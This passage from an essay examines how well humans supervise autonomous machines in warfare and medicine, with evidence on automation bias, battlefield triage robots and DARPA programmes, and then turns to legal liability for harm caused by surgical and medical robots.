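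These cases weaken the argument that adding a human always improves safety, because a supervisor who can stop a wrong action can usually also order one.

### Twenty seconds per target

A supervisor who is under no immediate threat should have more time to check for mistakes, but many officers approving air strikes in Gaza did not use that time, according to a report on Israel's war there.

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. A person had to approve each target, so Lavender is a useful example of how human approval works in practice, although it is not a robot in the sense used here.

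*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that the system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was male before authorising a bombing.

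The account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputes it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes its reply that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that the military's systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The military also called the published figures "baseless in fact". No independent body has published records that would show how long the approvals took.

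If the account is accurate, the check was short and tested for the wrong mistake. Confirming that a target is male would reveal when the system had confused a man with a woman, but not when it had made the more dangerous mistake of marking a civilian man as a militant.

The speed also lets an army approve more targets in the same time. The Cove mentions a disputed figure of 37,000 people on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An hour of analysis per name would take the same officer about 18 years.

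### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it that way.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the Iran school strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials called it nearly complete months ago. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who told Bloomberg that faulty intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed.

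The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined data from radar signals, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting so far establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The head of Central Command said humans kept the final say over what to strike.

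According to the officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, apparently expecting the software to do their checking. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying such flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them.

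People had information that could have prevented the strike on the school in Iran. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former and current officials blame people rather than AI. It also notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.

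The staff relied on the software, and the software used a record that the staff had not updated, so asking whether humans or AI were to blame is of limited use here. Another person approving the strike would not have helped if they had looked at the same record. A simple automated check might have helped more. According to NDTV, several targeting experts suggest comparing proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person for review.

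### Doctors also follow the machine

Automation bias can occur without a war or a one-minute deadline. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked, with suggestions they said came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 deliberately wrong.

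| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The group was small, with only five people in the most experienced category, and reading scans in an experiment differs from treating patients. Still, these doctors could see the original image, which gave them far more information than the Patriot crews had.

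A supervisor may also become worse at the task the machine has taken over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. It covered 19 experienced doctors and a few months on either side of the change, and does not show whether the effect lasts. But skill loss is a plausible explanation, and Hawley describes the same problem in pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Skill loss matters for any robot that returns control to a person when something goes wrong, because that person must then do the hardest part of the job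 with little recent practice.

Very little direct evidence exists on surgeons taking over from a robot that is acting by itself, because few robots do. When a surgeon had to take over in one of the rabbit experiments, the robot had not yet moved, so the appendix was intact and there was no rush. A harder test would have the robot start cutting in the wrong place without warning and measure how much tissue it damaged before the surgeon stopped it. The FDA wanted something similar for Sedasys, in the follow-up study of how staff responded to alarms.

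### Knowing a little about AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Descriptions of the adviser's competence also swayed participants. These results suggest that a short introductory course could make soldiers worse supervisors if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it fails. However, the participants were not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

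*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which were which, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants nevertheless reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were civilians, and their brief view of each image made it reasonable for them to be unsure. Real supervisors are often unsure too, because they also have little time to look.

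### How many machines can one person watch?

Armies hope that one operator will supervise many drones, and hospitals may someday want one surgeon to supervise several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists, proposed a measure called fan-out for the number of robots a person can handle:

*machines per supervisor = time a machine can be left alone ÷ attention each machine needs + 1*

Suppose a drone can safely fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of a supervisor's attention. While it flies alone, the supervisor has time for three others, so one person can supervise four drones (60 ÷ 20 + 1). If a careful check takes 60 seconds instead, the supervisor has time for only one other drone and can supervise two in total (60 ÷ 60 + 1).

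An organisation that wants to save staff can therefore double the number of machines per supervisor without improving the machines, by accepting a quicker check and entering the shorter time in the formula. The formula does not show what supervisors would miss in a shorter check.

It is also a best case. With four drones and 20 seconds each, the supervisor is busy for the whole 80-second cycle. If two drones need attention at once, one has to wait, and in combat many are likely to need it at once because the same jamming or attack affects them all. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of 200 drones. Giving each drone 20 seconds would leave every one of them unsupervised for about 66 minutes at a time, which may be acceptable when they are flying in formation but not when they are choosing whom to attack.

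At the other extreme, a ship's gun that has five seconds to hit a missile leaves no time for even one 20-second check.

### Certify the machine instead?

If people supervise machines so poorly, it may be better to rely on them less. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues for this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She thinks calls for meaningful human control, the disputed standard that many campaigners want in a treaty, miss the point. An operator with too much information and too little time does not have meaningful control. Even a person paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

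Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. First, senior people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Second, makers and armed forces have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it is well protected against hacking. She would also end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

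Cummings bases her case partly on human error. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings writes that a Tomahawk missile hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot does, and goes wrong only when a person picks the wrong target or enters it incorrectly.

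Minab is an example of that exception. As far as anyone has reported, the Tomahawks went where people had sent them. Certifying the missile would not have saved the school, because the failure was at Cummings's first level, where people decide that a target is legitimate. Under her proposal, people would make their decision earlier and more calmly, which helps only if they use the extra time to check.

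The main objection to the second level is that testers cannot foresee what an enemy will do. Cummings largely concedes this. In 2019 engineers did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would fail in unfamiliar conditions, and she cites software that misidentified a school bus lying on its side. She therefore wanted humans to keep choosing moving and unexpected targets until machines could be shown to do it better. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but an opponent can still study a certified weapon and look for a disguise or decoy that the testers never tried.

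Military testing has also been less rigorous than certification would require. *Machine Failing* cites government auditors who found that crews testing the Aegis system could predict the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Testing also revealed the Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but no one fixed it.

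Certification is more convincing in medicine than on the battlefield, where an enemy may try to deceive the machine. Anatomy varies and sensors fail, but neither is deliberate, so testers can learn a lot from a large sample of patients, as researchers did about defibrillator settings in the MADIT-RIT trial.

For weapons, the proposal works best against targets that look the same in testing and in war, such as a bridge or a missile in flight. It works worst where software has to tell a soldier from a farmer, and human supervisors are not very reliable at that distinction either.

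### When supervision works

Supervision is most likely to work when the supervisor has information that the machine lacks. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed the wider air picture, and the Minab reviewers needed the analyst's note from 2019. The Cove suggests a "second pair of eyes" for the riskier strikes that AI recommends, which is sensible as long as the second person looks at different evidence. The second Patriot battery provided a second view, but it made the shooting more likely.

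The supervisor also needs enough time to reach an independent judgment, and the machine must be able to wait safely. Surgery often allows this, for instance when a robot is milling bone. A drone circling over a road can usually wait too, if its link holds and it isn't under fire. In such cases the simplest safeguard is to make the machine wait until someone responds.

Supervisors must expect the machine to fail and know how it fails. Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually, by learning from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs a closer look. He recommends training on difficult cases instead of rote drills. The Army changed its courses after 2003 to include incidents like the two shootdowns, and it now teaches operators to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.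 The colonoscopy results suggest that doctors need similar training, such as regular sessions with the AI switched off.

The display also affects whether a supervisor catches mistakes. The Aegis screen did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and adding this would have been a small change. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that badly designed interfaces mislead even highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent when a system is upgraded. A "ready" command that sometimes means "fire" is the kind of inconsistency to avoid.

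Finally, the organisation has to accept that good supervision takes sustained effort. Hawley points to aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control as places where people stay wary for years without an accident to remind them, but he notes that this is hard to keep up. An organisation can also supervise too much. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, and fortunately no more Iraqi missiles came.

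## Who supervises a robot that treats the wounded on a battlefield?

A remote driver usually supervises a robot that carries the wounded, and a medic decides how to act on the findings of a robot that examines them. No army is known to use a robot that treats casualties by itself in combat. But the Pentagon is funding research on machines that treat the wounded and on software that decides whom to treat first without a person's approval.

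### Why armies want them

Drones have made it very dangerous to fetch the wounded. London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* describes a "kill zone" in Ukraine where surveillance drones find and attack whatever moves. They can spot vehicles well behind the front line, so an ambulance may come under attack long before it reaches a patient.

Waiting for evacuation can be deadly. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a ground robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground. Chemical weapons are another reason to send machines first. "You don't want your medics to become casualties, too," an Air Force researcher said in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026).

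Surgeons are also scarce in a large war. A surgeon could in theory operate from a safe distance, but remote surgery needs a fast and steady link, and the jamming that cuts off a drone pilot would cut off a surgeon too. The same argument for autonomy led to terminal guidance in drones.

### Robots that carry the wounded

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, but that total includes supply and combat missions. Ukrainian military intelligence says the robots of one unit, Artan, rescued 45 troops that summer. According to London Business News, the unit didn't disclose how many robots it used or how many trips they made, so the figure doesn't show how safe evacuation by robot is.

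People steer these robots from a distance. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes a seven-hour mission in which operators had to get two wounded soldiers past mud, possible minefields and Russian drones. News Maven's *Ukrainian ground drone saves life of wounded soldier on battlefield* describes a 58-kilometre journey during which a drone hit an armoured robot without further injuring the man inside. Other evacuations need several attempts, as the title of Murdoch (2026), *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, suggests. A newer, car-sized model can carry three wounded soldiers with no crew, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* (2026).

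A remote operator watching for mines can't do much for the patient. If a tourniquet slips, nobody on board can tighten it. If jamming cuts the operator's link to the robot, it may stop in the open with the patient inside.

Self-driving would help with the second problem. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes American off-road vehicles that drive themselves but need a person's approval to fire. That division makes sense for a combat vehicle, but in an ambulance, driving is the dangerous action, because a bad choice of route can kill the patient.

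### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, ran a three-year competition for machines that help with triage. A member of Carnegie Mellon University's team said in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*, "We simply do not have enough responders for mass-casualty incidents."

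The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in Texas in November 2026. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that about 500 volunteers with fake wounds played the casualties, and that DARPA compared the robot-assisted teams with two medics working alone.

RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million first prize. Its drones mapped open ground while three robot dogs searched buildings and looked under vehicles. Each dog estimated a casualty's pulse from tiny changes in facial colour, and breathing from chest movement. Software then calculated who should be evacuated first. The medics saw the casualties as coloured pins on a map and chose whom to treat, according to Herschbach (2026) in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*.

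RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while the medics working alone found about half. But Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that people steered the robots manually for almost 40% of each run, just under the limit for an autonomy bonus.

The people playing casualties were also healthy. Actors can't fake abnormal vital signs, so to test vital-sign readings the organisers used endurance athletes with a resting pulse of around 40 and people pedalling exercise bikes. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor and retired colonel who runs the programme, says the models still have to be checked on real patients.

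The robots had to stay at least two metres from every casualty, and the drones at least six, so people gave all the treatment. The software's ranking of casualties still matters a great deal, because a medic may not reach someone ranked too low in time to see the mistake, whereas a medic sent to someone ranked too high will notice it on arrival. In the final, RoboScout paused treatment five minutes before the end to review its priorities and caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding.

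Nothing worked for the team on the first day, so it retrained its models overnight. That is fine in a competition, but a company that retrained the models in a medical device already in use might need a new FDA review.

### Robots that would treat them

DARPA now wants robots that touch the patient. Peck (2026), in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, describes "medicbots" that would join together to drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs. DARPA's *Surgical* announces $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate independently, with a scored competition in March 2027. Operating on the wounded would be a big step for robots like SRT-H, which has worked only on tissue outside the body.

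Giving fluids is a more realistic task. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh began a Pentagon-funded project in 2019, Trauma Care in a Rucksack, to fit autonomous treatment into a backpack. In closed-loop resuscitation, a device measures blood pressure and software adjusts the flow of fluid, or of a drug that narrows blood vessels. Pittsburgh researchers have stabilised pigs with bleeding livers this way for up to three hours, some during transport by road and air. Closed-loop ventilators similarly adjust a patient's oxygen or breathing support.

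The principle is the same as in an insulin pump, but a bleeding patient is harder to manage. Raising the blood pressure too far can restart the bleeding, and a low reading may only mean that a sensor has slipped.

The US Army is also testing simpler tools that only advise. In May 2026, medics in Poland tried sensors with software meant to detect internal bleeding and other hidden dangers. Hepburn writes in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* that the Army chose six suppliers from 198 submissions and wanted tools that soldiers without medical training could also use. These soldiers would formally make the decisions, but they would have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

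### In the Moment: copying a trusted medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme aims to develop algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" in areas such as combat triage, which means that no human would approve their decisions (quoted in Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*). So far, the programme has removed human approval only in simulations.

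Experienced medics disagree about hard cases. If one soldier is close to death and three others are moderately wounded, some medics would go to the first soldier and some to the other three. Because there is no agreed right answer, DARPA's In the Moment programme tests whether an algorithm decides as a trusted person would. DARPA (2022) planned to give the algorithm and the person the same scenarios and compare their responses. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate the decision.

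Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. A medic answers a series of short scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute, such as how much the medic cares about saving the greatest number of lives.
2. Software turns the answers into a probability distribution, which captures how consistent the medic is as well as which way the medic leans.
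3. Developers set an algorithm to match a chosen profile. In the version that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a language model scores how strongly each option expresses the attribute, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the target.
4. Researchers measure how far the algorithm's pattern of decisions is from the medic's.
5. The medic looks at decisions by unnamed decision-makers and rates how far to trust them.

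The measure in step 4 is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*divergence = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)*

P is the person's pattern, Q is the algorithm's, and M is the average of the two. D(P, M) adds up p × log₂(p/m) over all possible outcomes, where p and m are an outcome's probabilities in P and M. The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In a simplified case where a medic favours the greater number in 80% of scenarios and an algorithm does so in 20%, the divergence is about 0.28.

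The medic and the algorithm can show the same overall pattern of choices and still disagree in particular scenarios. If both favour the greater number 80% of the time, the divergence between their patterns is 0, but they could disagree in up to 40% of scenarios.

### What the programme found

In an early trial with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, a closer match did not predict more trust. In the next study, it predicted more trust for the attribute about the number of lives saved, but not for the one about patients' quality of life afterwards. Cohn and colleagues then recalculated the scores with a new method and found the effect for both attributes. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if they had chosen the method beforehand.

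Later results were better. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When the staff had to delegate to either an algorithm matched to them or an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, 85% was the target for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and also covers cybersecurity.

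Trust ratings had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the closeness of the match, so the match explained around 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the 85% result, since a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority.

The participants in the studies by Cohn and colleagues didn't know whether a decision-maker was human or AI. Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, ran similar trials in October 2025 and reports in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* that medics learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. Withholding this information is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the decisions themselves, but it doesn't show whether medics would hand patients over to something they knew was a machine.

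More importantly, a medic's trust in an algorithm doesn't show that it provides good care. People tend to trust software that agrees with them, as Smith and colleagues also found with 263 civilians with no medical training. An algorithm built to match a medic's leanings will probably also miss some of the things the medic misses, so the medic will see little to object to.

The best argument for the programme is that these choices have to rest on somebody's values, and a trusted medic's are better than whatever values a language model picked up in training. In that sense the medic's profile resembles an approved plan, except that software inferred the plan from a few answers and the medic has not approved it. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they used six in their last study.

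### Weapon rules and device rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to triage software, which isn't a weapon. A stretcher robot can therefore drive itself, and software can rank casualties, without the senior reviews that many autonomous weapons need. Mounting a gun on the stretcher robot could bring it under the directive.

American device law applies to the armed forces' medical products. Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, so one that hauls ammunition is not a medical device, but the same robot sold for moving patients might be. The exemption for software that only advises health professionals would probably apply to few battlefield robots, because it doesn't cover advice to soldiers without medical training or software that analyses signals from medical sensors.

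In 2017 Congress considered letting the Pentagon on its own authorise unapproved medical products for troops. The compromise, Public Law 115-92, leaves the decision with the FDA but lets the Pentagon ask for faster development and review. The law also widened emergency use authorisation, through which the FDA can temporarily allow an unapproved product. Military emergencies previously qualified only if they involved a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. They can now involve other specific and imminent threats to soldiers' lives, including bullets and explosives.

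The FDA can grant such an authorisation only if it concludes that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. In 2018 the agency used the new power to allow French freeze-dried plasma for American troops. It could authorise a closed-loop resuscitation device in the same way. The law sets no minimum level of human supervision, though the FDA can attach conditions on who may use a product and how.

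### What the Geneva Conventions require

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, even if one of them is an enemy. A robot could follow this rule better than a medic who recognises a friend among the wounded, since a pulse reading doesn't depend on the patient's uniform. But software can discriminate without anyone intending it. For example, cameras that read the pulse from skin colour have often worked less well on dark skin, and a wrong reading could delay a patient's treatment.

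In the Moment raises a more awkward problem because two of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues measured were "merit focus", putting patients first according to their moral responsibility for the situation, and "affiliation focus", favouring one's own unit. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a language model set to value moral desert first treats a person who tried to stop a thief, and then the thief.

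Studying these preferences is reasonable because real medics have them, but copying them into a machine that sets priorities in war would conflict with Article 12. Dstl's question about affiliation assumes comparable injuries, so the preference would only break ties, but the article doesn't allow that either. An army could use the same technology to avoid this conflict by setting both attributes to zero, whatever the medic prefers. The medic might then trust the algorithm less, and the programme would score it as less well aligned.

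The conventions also protect medical transport from attack, and they don't require the transport to have a crew. Additional Protocol I defines medical transport as any means of transport assigned exclusively, even if temporarily, to medical work under the control of a competent authority. A robot that takes ammunition to the front and brings a wounded soldier back is a lawful target on the way out, and a Russian drone pilot may not be able to tell which trip it is on. The wounded soldier is protected from deliberate attack whatever the robot's legal status. Using separate, clearly marked robots for evacuation would strengthen the legal protection, but it might not stop the attacks.

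Drones that search for casualties are hard to reconcile with the protocol's rules on medical aircraft. The protocol forbids these aircraft to search for the wounded near the front without the enemy's prior agreement, and it bars them from gathering intelligence. A drone that maps every person in an area comes very close to gathering intelligence.

### Consent, and a choice nobody approved

Doctors may generally give an unconscious patient urgent treatment on the assumption that the patient would agree. This works for an established treatment, whoever or whatever delivers it, but is harder to justify for an experimental robot. American rules allow some emergency research without individual consent under strict conditions, including consultation with the community the patients will come from. Defence law adds further limits. Under an emergency authorisation, people must normally be told that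 they can refuse the product, but the president can waive that option for troops on national security grounds.

Pamplin points out that trauma patients can't consent in advance because nobody knows when they will need care. Soldiers are a partial exception, since an army knows whom it is sending to the front and could ask them before they leave. A soldier might agree to robotic treatment the way a heart patient agrees to a defibrillator. But soldiers may not feel free to refuse something their commanders want.

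No specific rule in American or international law assigns responsibility for a triage choice that no medic approved. Military medicine has a useful precedent, because medics already give some treatments under protocols that a doctor has signed beforehand. A robot could work under a similar protocol, with a named doctor responsible for its contents and a commander responsible for the decision to send the robot. DARPA's In the Moment program would complicate this arrangement, because the algorithm's priorities could come from a medic who is far away and knows nothing about the casualties.

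The robot would also have to save its readings and rankings. Otherwise, if a soldier it had ranked last died, nobody could check whether there was a medical reason for the ranking.

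## Who is legally liable when a robot's own action causes harm?

Because a robot can't be sued, anyone it injures has to find a person, company or government to hold responsible. This is much easier after an operation than after an air strike. But even in medicine, American patients often have the fewest legal claims against the makers of the most autonomous devices.

### Suing the surgeon or the hospital

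If a robot mills a patient's bone in the wrong place and damages a nerve, the patient can sue the surgeon for negligence. The patient has to prove that the surgeon was less careful or skilful than a competent surgeon would have been, and that this caused the injury. A bad result alone does not prove negligence, because careful surgeons have bad results too.

When a robot does the cutting, any negligence by the surgeon will usually lie in choosing an unsuitable patient, approving a bad plan, registering the bone carelessly or failing to stop the robot in time. If the surgeon made none of these mistakes, the negligence claim against them fails. So the more a robot does by itself, the fewer ways a surgeon has to be negligent. Courts could respond by expecting surgeons to supervise more closely, but people are often bad at close supervision.

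A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to maintain a robot or letting an unprepared surgeon use it. People other than patients also sue. JD Supra describes the case of an Arizona nurse who says the arm of a Mako surgical robot "released" during an operation and struck her hand.

### Suing the maker

A patient can also claim that the robot was defective. American law recognises three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means one robot differs from its design, perhaps because of a badly fitted part. A design defect makes the whole model unsafe. A warning defect means the maker did not adequately disclose a risk.

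Software that has learned from examples does not fit neatly into these categories. Suppose a robot like SRT-H reached hospitals and clipped the wrong duct in one operation out of 500. If every copy of the software were identical, the robot would have no manufacturing defect. In many states, the injured patient would have to show that a safer design was feasible to prove a design defect, which could require an expert to argue that different training data would have prevented the error. The maker might make the serious argument that surgeons make the same mistake more often, but that would not help the patient.

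Courts have little experience deciding who is liable when a robot's own action causes harm. Plaintiffs filed 123 product liability claims between 2000 and 2017 against Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, but a surgeon controls the da Vinci throughout an operation.

### Whom the maker has to warn

The maker of a medical product can usually meet its duty to warn patients by properly warning their doctors instead. Lawyers call the doctor a "learned intermediary", who is supposed to understand the risks, judge whether the product suits the patient and decide what to tell the patient.

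The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) limited how far a maker can rely on this rule. In 2008 a urologist used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The urologist had performed 80 to 100 prostate removals by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. This was his first unsupervised robotic operation. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients who were obese or had had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had had three such surgeries. The urologist also did not follow Intuitive's instruction to tilt the patient steeply head-down.

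Taylor suffered a torn rectum, kidney failure, respiratory failure, and nerve and muscle damage that left him unable to walk without help. He died about four years later. The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial. Intuitive went to trial, and the jury found that it had adequately warned the surgeon.

The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered whether Intuitive had also warned the hospital. The hospital owned the robot and had to decide which surgeons were ready to use it. It had required surgeons to do only two supervised operations, while experts testified that they needed 150 to 250 operations to become confident. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. At a new trial, Intuitive could still argue that the surgeon's own negligence was the real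 cause.

The ruling binds only courts in Washington State. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

The rule that a manufacturer need only warn the doctor assumes that the doctor exercises independent judgment about how the product is used on the patient. This reasoning weakens as devices become more autonomous. A surgeon using a da Vinci robot exercises that judgment throughout the operation, but a doctor who prescribes an insulin pump that sets itself up and adjusts its own doses does so only once, when prescribing it, and the patient then lives with the pump. There is a good case for requiring companies to warn the users of such devices directly, whatever they have told the doctor.

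### When federal approval blocks a claim

The second American limit matters more for autonomous devices. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in heavily calcified arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic.

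The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, and the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this approval barred the claims against Medtronic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the barred claims include strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling, to the extent that they would add to or differ from federal requirements.

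In the opinion, available on FindLaw, the majority reasoned that federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that differ from the FDA's or add to them, and that a jury in effect imposes one when it finds an approved design unsafe. The majority added that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighed the device's benefits against its risks, whereas a jury sees the injured patient but not those the device helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take away patients' access to the courts without saying so.

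The same bar does not apply to devices that the FDA has cleared through the 510(k) route, because the agency has only compared them with older devices. This produces an odd pattern:

- A patient injured by the TSolution One, the bone-milling robot, can sue its maker over the design, because the robot has 510(k) clearance.
- A patient injured by an implanted defibrillator mostly cannot, because defibrillators need premarket approval. The same would have been true of Sedasys, the sedation machine.
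- The Supreme Court has not decided the question for devices that used the De Novo route, such as the Control-IQ insulin software.

This bar has already blocked claims by defibrillator patients. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of defibrillator wire, the Sprint Fidelis, because it could break. A broken wire could make the device give repeated unnecessary shocks or fail to give a lifesaving one. Thousands of patients sued, and federal courts dismissed their main consolidated case based on *Riegel*. Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay about $268 million to settle, although the patients were bargaining from a weak position.

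*Riegel* does not bar "parallel" claims, in which the patient argues that the maker broke the federal requirements, for instance by building a device that did not match its approved specifications. The patient has to identify the violation, and the evidence is often in the company's files. A patient may also be able to sue the doctor who chose a defibrillator's settings. But if the doctor chose sensibly and the device matched its approved design, a patient it wrongly shocks may have nobody to sue.

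If the FDA puts more autonomous surgical robots in its highest risk class, as some people expect, their patients could end up in the same position. The surgeon would do less that could count as negligent, and federal approval would protect the maker. Strict review should reduce injuries, but it doesn't compensate people who are still injured. Congress could address this by allowing lawsuits against the maker or by setting up a fund that pays without proof of fault, as it did for vaccine injuries.

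### ROBODOC in the German courts

The best-known litigation over a robot that cut by itself took place in Germany. The American company behind ROBODOC could not get the FDA's permission to sell the robot in the United States in the 1990s, so it sold it abroad, according to Caetano (2008). An accident hospital in Frankfurt signed a contract to buy one in May 1994. Over the next ten years, about 10,000 patients in Germany had ROBODOC hip operations. The press was enthusiastic at first, but patients who had been harmed began to speak out, and many sued.

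KevinMD's *Nobody's safe* (2005) quotes a report that a group of German patients had sued the robot's maker, calling the robot "defective and dangerous". The company was already in financial trouble. Anyone who sues a small robotics firm runs the risk that it can't pay if they win.

The most important ruling is *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), which Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) issued on June 13, 2006. It concerned what a hospital must tell a patient about a new treatment method. The court did not regard using ROBODOC as malpractice in itself. But it held that a patient must be able to choose between the conventional operation, with its known risks, and a new one that promises advantages but may carry unknown dangers. Erbsen (2006) explains in *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* that a general but unmistakable warning is enough, because doctors can't describe unknown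 risks in detail.

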